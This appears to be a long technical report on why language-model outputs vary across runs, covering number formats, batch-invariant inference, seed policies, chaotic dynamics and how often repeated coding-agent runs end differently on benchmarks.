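Yuan and colleagues measured how much greedy results vary across 12 settings that researchers might plausibly use, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs (two or four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They repeated each test in the number formats BF16, FP16 and FP32, which store 7, 10 and 23 bits of a number's fractional part, respectively. Two of their four models write out long reasoning before they answer. The table gives standard deviations across the 12 settings on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

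| Model | Accuracy, BF16 (points) | Accuracy, FP16 (points) | Accuracy, FP32 (points) | Answer length, BF16 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 119 |

With only 30 problems, each answer is worth 3.3 points, so even the largest spread in accuracy amounts to fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the BF16 spread was between 0.8 and 1.6 points for all four models.

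The texts varied far more than the scores. On MATH500 in BF16, the 12 settings gave outputs that were not all identical on 78% to 100% of problems, depending on the model. In FP32, this happened on only 2% to 9% of problems. Greater precision also delayed the first difference. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it appeared after an average of 65 tokens in BF16, 395 in FP16 and about 1,800 in FP32.

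Reasoning models diverge most, partly because their answers are so long. Yuan and colleagues allowed them up to 32,768 tokens, against 2,048 for the others, which gives small errors more chances to change a token and more room to grow afterwards. The two most likely next tokens are also often very close in probability in reasoning models. Where two answers diverged in one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one setting. Under another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Du and colleagues also found that exact agreement was 10 to 15 points lower for reasoning models than for instruction-tuned models of the same size.

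The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it compares different settings with one another and both explanations predict differences between them. It does show that changing only the batch size has little effect on the scores. The standard deviation of the top token's probability averaged between 0.2 and 0.5 percentage points in BF16, and less than 0.1 points in FP16.

Yuan and colleagues argue that numerical error also makes sampled results less reproducible, but their evidence for this is weaker. They sampled 64 answers to each AIME problem at temperature 0.7 and found that average accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.9 points across six settings. Sampling could produce a spread of that size by itself. If $p(1-p)$ averages 0.1 over the problems, where $p$ is the chance of solving one, the expected standard deviation is

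$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{30 \times 64}} \approx 0.7 \text{ points}.$$

For one of the reasoning models, the spread was larger in FP32 than in BF16, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the small number of problems and to sampling.

Computing everything in FP32 takes roughly twice the memory and time of BF16. A proposed compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of MATH500 problems with differing texts below 3.4%.

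### Which tokens flip

A service may run one copy of a model in BF16 and another in FP16 because of default settings. Du and colleagues ran six models with between 1.1 and 7 billion parameters in both formats on the same GPU, using greedy decoding to generate replies of up to 256 tokens. Depending on the model and test, the two formats produced different texts for 49% to 100% of prompts.

They also give an exact condition for when this happens. Let $z_1$ be the top token's score in one format, $z_j$ the score of some other token, and $\Delta z$ the change in a score on moving to the other format. Token $j$ overtakes the top token if

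$$\Delta z_j - \Delta z_1 \;>\; z_1 - z_j .$$

Two tokens swap places in the ranking only if their scores change by different amounts and the difference exceeds the gap between the scores. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, a single score typically changed by 0.026, which suggests that the changes in two scores differ by about 0.037. If two tokens share all the probability, a gap of 0.037 between their scores puts them at 50.9% and 49.1%.

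TinyLlama produced different texts in its two formats for 59 of 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test. At the first differing token, the median gap between the top two scores was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases it was exactly zero. At comparable points in the 41 matching texts, the median gap was 5.9. The accumulated rounding error in the network was no larger in the replies that diverged, so a flip depends mainly on how close the top two tokens' scores are.

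BF16's coarseness helps explain the exact ties. Between 16 and 32, the format can represent only multiples of 0.125, so scores that differ by less can round to the same number. The gap between "know" and "have" in the first of the two answers above corresponds to a score difference of 0.125, or one step.

Du and colleagues used this finding to design a fix. Whenever the top two scores are within 0.001 of each other, the software recomputes the network's final layer, which produces the scores, in FP32. This happened at about 1% of steps and added less than 4% to the running time. On the GSM8K problems, the fix raised exact agreement between TinyLlama's two formats from 41% to 63%. Recomputing the layer at every step took about two and a half times as long and gave slightly less agreement, 60%, because it also changed scores at steps where the formats already agreed.

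The repair helps only in some settings. Agreement rose by 36 points for Llama-3.2-3B but by only 3 for Qwen2.5-3B on the same type of GPU, and it did not rise at all for Qwen models whose two formats never produced the same text. The repair made no difference at a batch size of eight, and it added one point when all the network's main multiplications used an 8-bit format. It might help someone replaying single requests for an audit, but it probably wouldn't help a service handling many users at once.

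Different text can still lead to the same result. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote programs for the HumanEval coding test in BF16 and FP16, the two formats produced the same text on 26% of problems and the same test result on 98%. On 100 GSM8K problems, however, the format determined whether the same model's answer was correct on 19. The overall scores barely differed, at 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16, because nine answers were right only in BF16 and ten only in FP16. The steady MATH500 averages that Yuan and colleagues report could hide similar reversals. For Llama-3.2-3B, which solved 66% of the GSM8K problems, correctness changed on only 2%.

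### What providers promise

These experiments all used open models. The companies that host closed models warn customers to expect some variation but don't say how often it occurs. Anthropic tells developers that even at temperature 0.0 "the results will not be fully deterministic". Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* says that a fixed seed gives the same response on a best-effort basis, without a guarantee.

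In guidance from 2023, OpenAI tells users to expect mostly identical outputs if the seed, the other settings and the "system fingerprint" (a code for the state of its servers) all match. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, says some variability is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match.

A seed can't guarantee identical replies because it fixes only the random numbers, and rounding can still slightly shift the probability boundaries between tokens. If a boundary moves by 0.3 percentage points, about three draws in a thousand will select a different token. At the rates Yuan and colleagues measured in BF16, two replies with the same seed could be expected to diverge within a few hundred tokens, so one-word answers would nearly always match but long pieces of reasoning rarely would. That estimate comes from small open models, and commercial services may use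 different arithmetic.

Providers are removing some of these controls. A user on OpenAI's developer forum reports, in the thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, that the newer Responses interface has no seed setting and that the older Chat Completions interface marks its own as deprecated. OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting. LiteLLM, which makes software for sending requests to different providers, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature other than the default. Users of these Claude models therefore can't request greedy decoding. Anthropic's documentation for earlier models gives the default temperature as 1.0, at which sampling creates far more uncertainty than rounding does.

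### When the options are nearly tied

Suppose a model has to answer A or B in a single token and gives A a probability of 60%. The two scores differ by 0.41, about eleven times the typical rounding difference of 0.037 in TinyLlama. Even a shift of 0.125, like the one between "know" and "have", would leave A well ahead, so greedy decoding would choose A virtually every time. If A's probability were 50.5%, the gap would be only 0.02, and the server's load could change the answer.

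At temperature 1, a shift of 0.037 in the score difference changes A's probability by only about one percentage point. In the 60% case, the best forecaster would be wrong 39% to 41% of the time instead of exactly 40%.

When a model reasons at length before deciding, its top two candidate words are almost certain to be nearly tied at some points, and rounding differences will sometimes change which one it picks. The effect on the decision depends on where the alternative lines of reasoning lead. If nearly all of them end in a refusal, rounding will change the wording but not the decision. If they split evenly between refusing and complying, a switch between "know" and "have" early in the text could change the decision, even if the model assigns its answer a high probability by the time it gives it. Running the model repeatedly with sampling gives a rough indication of how the lines of reasoning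 split, although greedy replies aren't random samples of what the model might write.

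## Would exact repeatability make decisions forecastable?

A server's load affects a reply only because the software adds numbers in a different order depending on the batch size. Thinking Machines has written software that keeps the order fixed, so identical requests get identical replies under greedy decoding. If the random seed is also fixed, sampled runs repeat exactly too. The model then always makes the same decision when given the same text, but this helps a forecaster less than it might seem.

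### Keeping the sums in order

Three operations in a typical model add up long lists of numbers: normalisation (which rescales a token's activations to a standard size), matrix multiplication and attention. The other steps work on each number separately, so batch size rarely affects them.

For normalisation, it's enough for each core to process whole tokens, because the order of the additions is then the same for 200 tokens as for 2,000. When there are only a few tokens, the simplest remedy is to leave the spare cores idle instead of splitting sums among them, since such small jobs finish quickly anyway.

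Software for matrix multiplication usually includes many versions of the routine and picks whichever is fastest for the size of the job. Thinking Machines uses one version for every size, which is about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library. The slowdown is greatest for very small batches.

Attention is harder because the model adds one token at a time to each reply but has to combine it with the whole text so far. For a long text, this would be very slow if cores sat idle, so the software splits the sum among them. It normally bases the number of parts on how many cores it needs to keep busy. A text of 1,000 tokens might be split into four parts of 250 at a quiet moment and two of 500 at a busy one. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the parts instead, so the same text always splits into three parts of 256 tokens and one of 232. It also stores new tokens alongside the old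 ones before it starts the sum, so the grouping doesn't depend on how many tokens were already in memory.

The changes that made all 1,000 replies about Richard Feynman identical also slowed the model down. Thinking Machines timed this by requesting 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each from Qwen3-8B on one GPU. The standard version of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and one with a better attention routine took 42. The company had made little effort to optimise the code. According to Joshi and colleagues, later deterministic modes in vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, have reduced the slowdown but are still noticeably slower than the normal modes.

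Even with batch invariance, a different GPU or a new software version can change the rounding, so a reply that has been stable for months may change when the provider upgrades its servers.

### What a replay requires

A forecaster with the weights, the prompt, the seed and the same arithmetic can predict every decision correctly by doing the run in advance, but this takes as much computation as the run itself. If the run involves an agent, the environment also has to respond exactly as it will in the real run.

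Replay works well when the same inputs recur. A company that sends the same 500 prompts to a model every night can run them once and know every later decision until something in the system changes. Replay doesn't help much when customers write their own messages, because each message is new and the forecaster has to run the model to learn what it will do.

Agents are harder to replay because their tools return information such as the current time, search results and the contents of a database. The agent also must not take real actions during a rehearsal, such as issuing a refund, so the forecaster has to simulate the tools. The simulated results have to match what the real tools will return, which the forecaster may not be able to predict.

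Fixing the seed also doesn't help a forecaster who can't work out which option the seed selects. Suppose a model refuses each of 100 prompts with 73% probability, and each prompt arrives ten times. A forecaster who always predicts refusal can expect to be right about 730 times out of 1,000, whether or not the seed is fixed. With fresh random draws, the standard deviation of the number of correct forecasts is 14. If each prompt keeps its own fixed seed, it is 44, because the forecaster is either right all ten times about a prompt or wrong all ten times. With a fixed seed, the forecaster can use the first answer to a prompt to predict later ones, but only if the same prompt comes back.

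Recomputation is better suited to checking a finished run. A checker who has the weights, the seed and the full text can test whether the seed yields the recorded token at each position. This is usually much faster than generating the text, because the model can process all the positions at once instead of one at a time. Rounding differences also matter less, because the checker continues from the recorded text after a mismatch. If rounding changes three draws in a thousand, about 997 of every 1,000 tokens will match, whereas a replay that continues from its own output would probably diverge within a few hundred tokens. But the check needs the finished text, so it can't forecast a run.

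### The uncertainty moves to the input

If a model always makes the same decision in a given situation, the probability $p_x$ of a yes in situation $x$ is either 0 or 1. The term $p_x(1-p_x)$ is then always zero, and the law of total variance reduces to

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) \;=\; \operatorname{Var}(p_x).$$

The only remaining uncertainty is which prompts lead to yes. In principle, a forecaster with the prompt and the weights could remove it. In practice, a forecaster who doesn't run the model would need another way to tell which prompts lead to yes.

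Whether a forecaster can predict an exactly repeatable decision without running the model depends on how the model makes it. With greedy decoding, a one-token answer is easy to forecast if the same option leads clearly under every wording of a request. But suppose the model reasons at length first, and small differences in wording send the reasoning in different directions. Each wording then has a fixed outcome, but 60% of the wordings may lead to refusal and 40% to compliance, with no visible pattern. A forecaster who can't run the model can then do no better than predict refusal every time, which will be right for 60% of the wordings.

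Real models are sensitive to wording even at temperature zero, as we saw earlier in the forced choices between competing values. Rounding may account for a little of that variation. Joshi and colleagues report that models which seem perfectly reliable on a standard prompt often fail when someone paraphrases it, reorders it or adds noise.

A forecaster who wants to avoid the computation a replay requires has to approximate, perhaps by using a compressed copy of the model or looking at how it handled similar prompts. These approximations work if small differences stay small but may fail if they grow.

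### How fast do small differences grow?

Chaos theory measures this with the Lyapunov exponent. Start two copies of a system a tiny distance $\delta_0$ apart and let them run under the same rules. If the distance after $t$ steps is approximately

$$\delta(t) \;\approx\; \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t},$$

then $\lambda$ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. The copies separate if it is positive and converge if it is negative. A chaotic system has a positive exponent but stays within bounds and never settles into a repeating cycle. The time before the difference reaches some tolerance $\Delta$ is

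$$t \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

With an exponent of 0.3 per step, a difference doubles every 2.3 steps. Each tenfold gain in the precision of the starting point extends the forecast by only about eight steps. This is why weather forecasts have a limited range even though the atmosphere obeys fixed laws.

A language model has several kinds of step, and each could have its own exponent. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, distinguishes the layers of the network, the updates during training and the tokens of a reply. Growth over the tokens matters most for forecasting a decision. An early study, *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2025), instead used a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" for growth from layer to layer, and concluded that language models are chaotic. The model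 it studied has 40 layers, so this kind of growth stops after 40 steps. The study also found that activations grew by 32% per layer over the first ten layers and by 8% per layer after that, but these figures measure the size of one set of activations, not the distance between two runs.

### Differences that stay hidden

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, tracked differences from token to token. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with greedy decoding and slightly changed the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the network. The changes were too small to correspond to any other wording of the prompt.

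About 90% of the pairs of runs followed the same pattern. Both runs produced identical text at first, though their activations differed slightly. Sometimes that difference shrank, which would mean a negative exponent. Eventually the runs chose different tokens, and the distance between them jumped and soon reached its maximum. Exponential curves fitted this pattern badly, so Jaca and colleagues concluded that they couldn't estimate the exponent robustly. Instead, they suggest counting the tokens before the texts first differ.

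The classical definition fits poorly because tokens are discrete. It assumes that two states can be arbitrarily close, but any two distinct texts differ by at least one token.

Another of their experiments, which limited how far back the model's attention could reach, suggests why the hidden difference persists. With a very short reach, the runs diverged almost at once. With an intermediate reach, they never diverged, because once the model had written enough identical tokens, the altered prompt was out of reach and nothing remained to separate the runs. With a long reach, the prompt stayed within reach and the runs eventually diverged. The difference seems to act as a constant small push that has no visible effect until two tokens are nearly tied, rather than growing by itself.

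If a numerical difference grows exponentially, making it eight times smaller delays the split by a fixed number of tokens. If the split instead happens only at a near-tie, it comes about eight times later, because sufficiently close ties are that much rarer. In the measurements by Yuan and colleagues described in the previous section, switching one reasoning model from BF16 to FP16, which is eight times finer, moved the first differing token from an average of 65 tokens to 395, about six times later. The comparison is rough, but this is close to the eightfold increase expected if splits depend on near-ties.

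FP32 is about 8,000 times finer than FP16, and its results fit neither explanation well. Exponential growth at a rate that matches the first two figures would delay the split by only about 1,400 more tokens. Yet more than 90% of FP32 replies never split, although some may have been too short to do so. If waiting were the only cause, the average split would come after more than three million tokens and almost no replies would have split, but between 2% and 9% did.

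Jaca and colleagues also infer that a model works out the distant future of its text as it goes along instead of encoding it in advance. Their data don't settle this, because they measured distances between activations and between sentence meanings, and two runs can take very different routes to the same decision.

### Loops without tokens

Some methods avoid discrete tokens. In Soft Thinking, for example, while reasoning, the model averages the embeddings of the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and uses the result as its next input. If "cat" has a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%, the next input is a 60:40 blend of their embeddings. Such blends can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, so the Lyapunov exponent is well defined.

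Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied a simplified version in which the prompt is fixed and the model sees only its latest blend, not the earlier ones. For models that use the same embeddings for input and output, one step of the loop multiplies a small difference by

$$DF \;=\; \frac{1}{T}\,\Sigma_p\, J .$$

Here $T$ is the temperature and $J$ measures how strongly the network's final activations respond to a change in its input. The matrix $\Sigma_p$ is the covariance of the token embeddings under the model's next-token probabilities. It is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability, so small differences gradually disappear. When several tokens with different embeddings have similar probabilities, a slight change in those probabilities moves the blend a long way. Near-ties between tokens therefore matter here, as they do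 in greedy decoding.

A loop either repeated a phrase such as "is it is it" or wandered chaotically, depending on the temperature and on a vector that Jones added to the activations. In one closely studied region, about 30% of the settings looked chaotic. When a sample of those settings ran for up to 100,000 steps, roughly a quarter eventually started repeating. Without the vector, changing the temperature produced chaos in 11 of 14 models.

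Jones also tested how much repeatability depends on whether a loop is chaotic. He ran 192 chaotic and 192 repeating loops twice in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only how the software grouped them into batches. The two runs' most probable tokens eventually differed in 173 of the chaotic loops but only seven of the repeating ones. The chaotic runs separated at about the time expected from their exponents. When the grouping stayed the same, every pair of runs matched exactly. In 16-bit BF16 arithmetic, nearly all the pairs of runs separated within a step or two, so whether a loop was chaotic made little difference.

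Batch-invariant software would remove differences caused by grouping. But if a forecaster ran a copy of a chaotic loop on another type of GPU, the copy would still diverge from the original at the same exponential rate.

### Do the answers change too?

Jones stresses that ordinary generation, in which the model picks tokens and the text keeps growing, is a different system from this loop. He also tested whether batching changes answers in more realistic settings. Four models answered 256 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, first in batches of 16 and then in batches of eight. The table shows how many final answers changed.

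| Model | Soft Thinking | Ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 21% | 2.3% (greedy) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.5% | 10.2% (sampled) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.9% | 21.5% (sampled) |
| QwQ-32B | 19.5% | 19.9% (sampled) |

The last three are reasoning models, and nearly all their changed answers came from problems on which at least one run reached a length limit. When both runs finished within the limits, none of 477 sampled answers changed and only three of 480 Soft Thinking answers did. This suggests that a model can often reason differently and still reach the same answer, as long as the length limit lets it finish.

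The evidence isn't conclusive, because problems a model finishes quickly are probably also easier. In a smaller follow-up with a longer limit, 17.2% of one model's sampled answers still changed. Jones cautions that the experiments don't establish how often answers change when the reasoning runs to completion.

Knowing that a loop is chaotic may also be of little help in forecasting the model's ordinary behaviour. Jones gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 4,000 problems that each involved multiplying a pair of two-digit numbers, and sampled its answers in the normal way. The model was 7.1 points less accurate on prompts whose continuous loop was chaotic, but those prompts were also harder, and the gap disappeared once he adjusted for difficulty. The entropy of the model's first token accounted for nearly all of the gap, and it is much easier to measure than a Lyapunov exponent.

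Farid writes that the exponent for ordinary generation "has not been measured for language models", but a table in the same review lists the divergence of nearby generations as measured, citing Jaca and colleagues and Jones. These statements are compatible because Jaca and colleagues observed divergence in ordinary text but couldn't fit a reliable exponent, while Jones measured exponents in a different kind of loop. An exponent for ordinary text would also need a modified definition, because the system's state is the entire text so far, which grows with every token and so never repeats.

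### Text that settles down

Some runs become easier to forecast as they go on. Farid had two small, older models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, continue 40 prompts for 320 tokens with greedy decoding. Each ended up repeating a passage over and over on 37 of the prompts.

Such loops also hold when the model samples its tokens. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the score of the token that continues the loop and that of its closest rival. If no other token matters, the chance of leaving the loop at that point is

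$$\frac{e^{-\Delta/T}}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}} .$$

In GPT-2, the smallest gap in a cycle was typically 0.36 in the second cycle and 3.63 in the twentieth. At temperature 0.5, this increase lowers the chance of leaving the cycle at the point where the gap is smallest from about one in three to one in 1,400. A forecaster who sees that the text has repeated 20 times can therefore predict the next token with great confidence.

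Loops can also form between whole replies. Farid describes research in which a model repeatedly paraphrased its own output and ended up alternating between two versions, even though it was sampling. This is a very simple agent loop, since each reply becomes the next input, and its later rounds are easier to forecast than its early ones.

Newer reasoning models can get stuck without repeating themselves exactly. Farid gave Qwen3-0.6B 18 mathematics problems and up to 1,024 tokens for each. At temperature 0.2, it kept returning to the same step in slightly different words each time, and it ran out of tokens on 13 problems. A forecaster would have had trouble predicting its wording but not its failure to finish. At temperature 0.6, it answered 61% of the problems correctly, against 28% at temperature 0.2, though 18 problems are too few to be sure of the difference.

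Lowering the temperature to make a model more repeatable can also change what the model does. Batch-invariant software with a fixed seed avoids this problem because it makes runs repeatable at the model's normal temperature.

### Does one repeatable answer hide the others?

Joshi and colleagues object to deterministic inference on broader grounds, arguing that a language model defines a probability distribution over replies and that a single fixed reply conceals it. In their experiments, tests with one greedy answer per prompt missed both abilities and weaknesses that repeated sampling revealed, and underestimated the risk of rare, dangerous replies. Methods that sample and compare several lines of reasoning became less accurate when the model could follow only one.

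These are good arguments against relying on greedy decoding. If a model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time when sampled, greedy decoding may never show it, while 300 sampled runs have a 95% chance of including at least one such reply. A forecaster who sees only a single repeatable refusal can't tell whether the model always refuses or refuses 60% of the time.

But output can be repeatable without greedy decoding. An evaluator can run the same prompt with 300 different seeds on batch-invariant software and get 300 different samples, and anyone with the same set-up can reproduce each one exactly. Joshi and colleagues define their strictest form of determinism as one that allows no sampling, which makes the conflict look greater than it is. Reproducible samples are compatible with the other goals they propose, which are a stable distribution of replies and a stable meaning.

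Thinking Machines uses batch-invariant software with sampling. In reinforcement learning, one program has the model write sample answers and another uses them to update its weights. Rounding can make the two programs compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. In one test, performance collapsed partway through training unless the company corrected for this mismatch. When both programs used identical arithmetic, training went smoothly without the correction.

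Joshi and colleagues also warn that determinism makes an attack reliable once someone has found it. This is a drawback if the service always uses the same seed or greedy decoding, although sampling offers limited protection against an attacker who can send the same request hundreds of times. Exact repeatability also helps defenders, who can reproduce a rare failure as often as they need while looking for its cause.

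## How soon do two runs of the same agent part, and how often do they end differently?

Two runs of an agent on the same task usually stop matching within the first few dozen tokens, even with greedy decoding. Most tasks still end the same way both times. The share that end differently determines how well anyone could forecast the result of a single run.

### The first differing token

Bjarnason and colleagues, whose two Django runs we described earlier, collected 60,000 runs to measure how runs diverge and how this affects their outcomes. They gave three models the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, each of which is a reported issue in an open-source Python project. The agent changes the code, and automated tests determine whether it has fixed the issue. They ran each model ten times per task at every combination of two temperatures and two scaffolds (the programs that carry out a model's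 commands and return the results).

The models included Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training as a coding agent. The researchers also used Devstral-2, a larger open-weight coding model, through its developer's service. They wrote the first scaffold, nano-agent, themselves and kept it minimal, so that none of the models could have seen it in training. The second scaffold, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview was trained in it.

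The divergence point of two runs is the first token at which they differ. In nano-agent, the median divergence point for DeepSWE-preview was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at temperature 0.6 and token 32 at temperature 0. Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length.

A split this early can't come from the environment, because the first tool result arrives only after the model has finished its first response. The two Django runs also diverged while the model was still reasoning, before it had called any tool.

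### Later splits, equally varied results

Greedy decoding made the median split come eleven times later for DeepSWE-preview and three to four times later for Qwen3-32B. If early splits caused results to vary, this delay might have made the results steadier. The table shows the average share of tasks solved per run, with the standard deviation across the ten runs in brackets.

| Model and scaffold | Usual temperature | Solved at usual temperature | Solved at temperature zero |
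|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

Temperature zero didn't make the scores noticeably more repeatable. Their spread didn't fall in any of the six comparisons. It rose in four, but those rises may be chance, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs can easily be off by a quarter. Temperature zero did change how often DeepSWE-preview succeeded, so a forecast based on that model's success rate at temperature 1 would have been badly wrong at zero.

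The delay probably makes little difference because almost the whole run still lies ahead at token 56. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examined 47 agent runs of 40 to 100 steps, on tasks that the agent solved between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. It estimated how the chance of success changed during a run by restarting the agent many times from successive points. The decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through, and only four runs had lost the task within the first five steps. The comparison is rough because the agents and tasks are different. But if decisive steps usually come that late, greedy decoding would have to postpone the split far beyond token 56 to keep many outcomes the same.

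### Tasks that end both ways

Researchers who run an agent several times per task often report two numbers. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ do, both averaged over tasks. If the agent solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$ and there are $N$ tasks, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i^k .$$

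Nobody knows the $p_i$ exactly, so Bjarnason and colleagues considered every way of choosing $k$ of their ten runs. Suppose the agent solved a task in four of the ten. Only six of the 252 ways to choose five runs contain no success, so the task's pass@5 is 97.6%. Its pass^5 is zero, because any five runs include at least one failure.

DeepSWE-preview, run in R2E-Gym at temperature 1, had a pass@5 of 52.9% (tasks solved at least once in five attempts) and a pass^5 of 15.5% (tasks solved in all five). Over five attempts, the agent would therefore succeed sometimes and fail sometimes on about 37% of tasks, the difference between the two figures. It would fail the remaining 47% every time.

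A task can end both ways and still have one outcome that is much more likely, so a perfect forecaster would be wrong about fewer than 37% of runs. The best possible accuracy on single runs must lie between about 80% and 91%. It would be about 80% if about 40% of the tasks were coin flips and the rest were certain. (Five coin tosses all match one time in 16, so some of the coin flips would look certain.) It would be 91% if every task had the same 91% chance of ending in its more likely way. Someone who always predicted failure would be right 66% of the time.

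The same figures imply that two runs would have different outcomes on 15% to 20% of tasks, or 75 to 100 of the 500. Their overall scores would typically differ by only about two points, because most of these differences cancel out.

Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent. At temperature 0.2, its pass@5 was 76.2% and its pass^5 was 49.1%, so 27% of tasks would both succeed and fail at least once in five attempts. By the same reasoning, its ceiling is between 86% and 94%.

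Of the configurations tested, Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature zero (greedy decoding) gained the most from four extra attempts. It solved 35.4% of tasks in one attempt and about 60% within five. If its runs had been identical, the extra attempts would have solved no more tasks.

### Pairs of greedy runs

Both of these scaffolds keep the whole history of a run in the model's context. Many agents in everyday use shorten that history, which could make them more or less repeatable. In *ReFold*, Su, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of shortening the context of a coding agent based on Qwen3.6-27B. To see how much their results varied by chance, they ran each of seven configurations twice on the same 50 tasks at temperature zero.

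| How the agent handles its history | Context limit (tokens) | Solved, first run | Solved, second run | Tasks whose result changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 256,000 | 37 | 39 | 8 |
| Folds finished steps into notes (ReFold) | 256,000 | 39 | 37 | 8 |
| Summarises when nearly full | 64,000 | 38 | 37 | 5 |
| Summarises and folds | 64,000 | 37 | 39 | 6 |
| Summarises when nearly full | 16,000 | 38 | 35 | 7 |
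| Moves old tool results to storage | 16,000 | 27 | 24 | 11 |
| Hides old tool results | 16,000 | 17 | 25 | 18 |

The agent that kept everything solved two more tasks the second time, because it gained five that it had failed before and lost three that it had solved. The agent with the 16,000-token limit summarised its history about five times per task, yet its results changed on about as many tasks as those of the agent that never summarised. With only 50 tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

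Hiding old tool results produced by far the most changes. Su and colleagues note that this agent worked closest to its context limit, where a few extra steps might make a run fail.

*WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) provides a larger set of paired runs with greedy decoding. An agent based on MiniMax M2.7 ran twice through Web-Bench, a benchmark of 50 web projects with 20 programming tasks each. The two runs differed only in the feedback the agent received after failing a task. The agent makes its first attempt at each task before it gets any feedback on that task, yet 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed on the first attempt in one run but not in the other. With another model, GLM-5, 104 of 820 tasks (12.7%) did so.

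If two runs agree on 88.5% of tasks, a perfect forecaster would be right between about 88.5% and 94% of the time, by the bounds derived earlier. But even always predicting failure would be right about 83% of the time, because MiniMax M2.7 passed only about 17% of tasks on the first attempt. Of the tasks it passed in at least one run, it passed only about half in both.

Web-Bench's rules make these figures hard to interpret. Each task builds on the one before, and if the agent fails a task twice, the test skips the rest of that project and counts every skipped task as a failure. MiniMax M2.7 never reached more than two-thirds of the tasks in either run, and a task that neither run reached counts as agreement. But one early difference can also cause a series of flips. In a project called "table", seven tasks passed in the first run and failed or went unreached in the second, while none changed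 the other way.

The extra feedback in the second run may have caused some of the flips that the WatchPoint paper treats as noise, because it could change the code that later tasks built on or whether the agent reached those tasks at all. The fairest comparison uses only the projects where the extra feedback was switched off, since both runs had the same set-up there. The results still differed a lot. In the five projects with both a web page and a server, the agent solved 38% of tasks within two attempts in one run and 17% in the other.

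Some agents are much more consistent. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) ran an agent three times on each of 100 data-processing tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent passed 65 tasks every time, failed 28 every time and had mixed results on the other seven, passing some runs and failing others. With DeepSeek-3.2 and GPT-4o, it had mixed results on 21 or 22 tasks.

### Comparing agents that succeed at different rates

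An agent that nearly always fails has few chances to disagree with itself, so flip rates alone can mislead. The intraclass correlation corrects for this. It is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. If $\bar p$ is the average success rate and $d$ the share of tasks on which two runs end differently, it equals

$$\rho \;=\; \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_x)}{\bar p(1-\bar p)} \;=\; 1-\frac{d}{2\,\bar p(1-\bar p)} .$$

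$\rho$ is the fraction of the Brier score that a forecaster can eliminate by learning each task's success rate instead of only the average. At 1, each task ends the same way on every run. At 0, every task has the same chance of success, so knowing which task the agent faces doesn't improve the forecast.

Mustahsan and colleagues proposed this measure for agents in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025). Bjarnason and colleagues report that the paper found stability to vary with task complexity and model capability. The formula also gives values for the agents above, using their published success rates and the number of tasks whose outcome changed. The values for Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview are ranges because pass@5 and pass^5 don't determine a single value.

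| Agent | Success rate | Two runs differ on | Intraclass correlation | Accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, data processing | about 68% | 5% | 0.89 | 95–98% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 64% | 11–14% | 0.69–0.77 | 86–94% |
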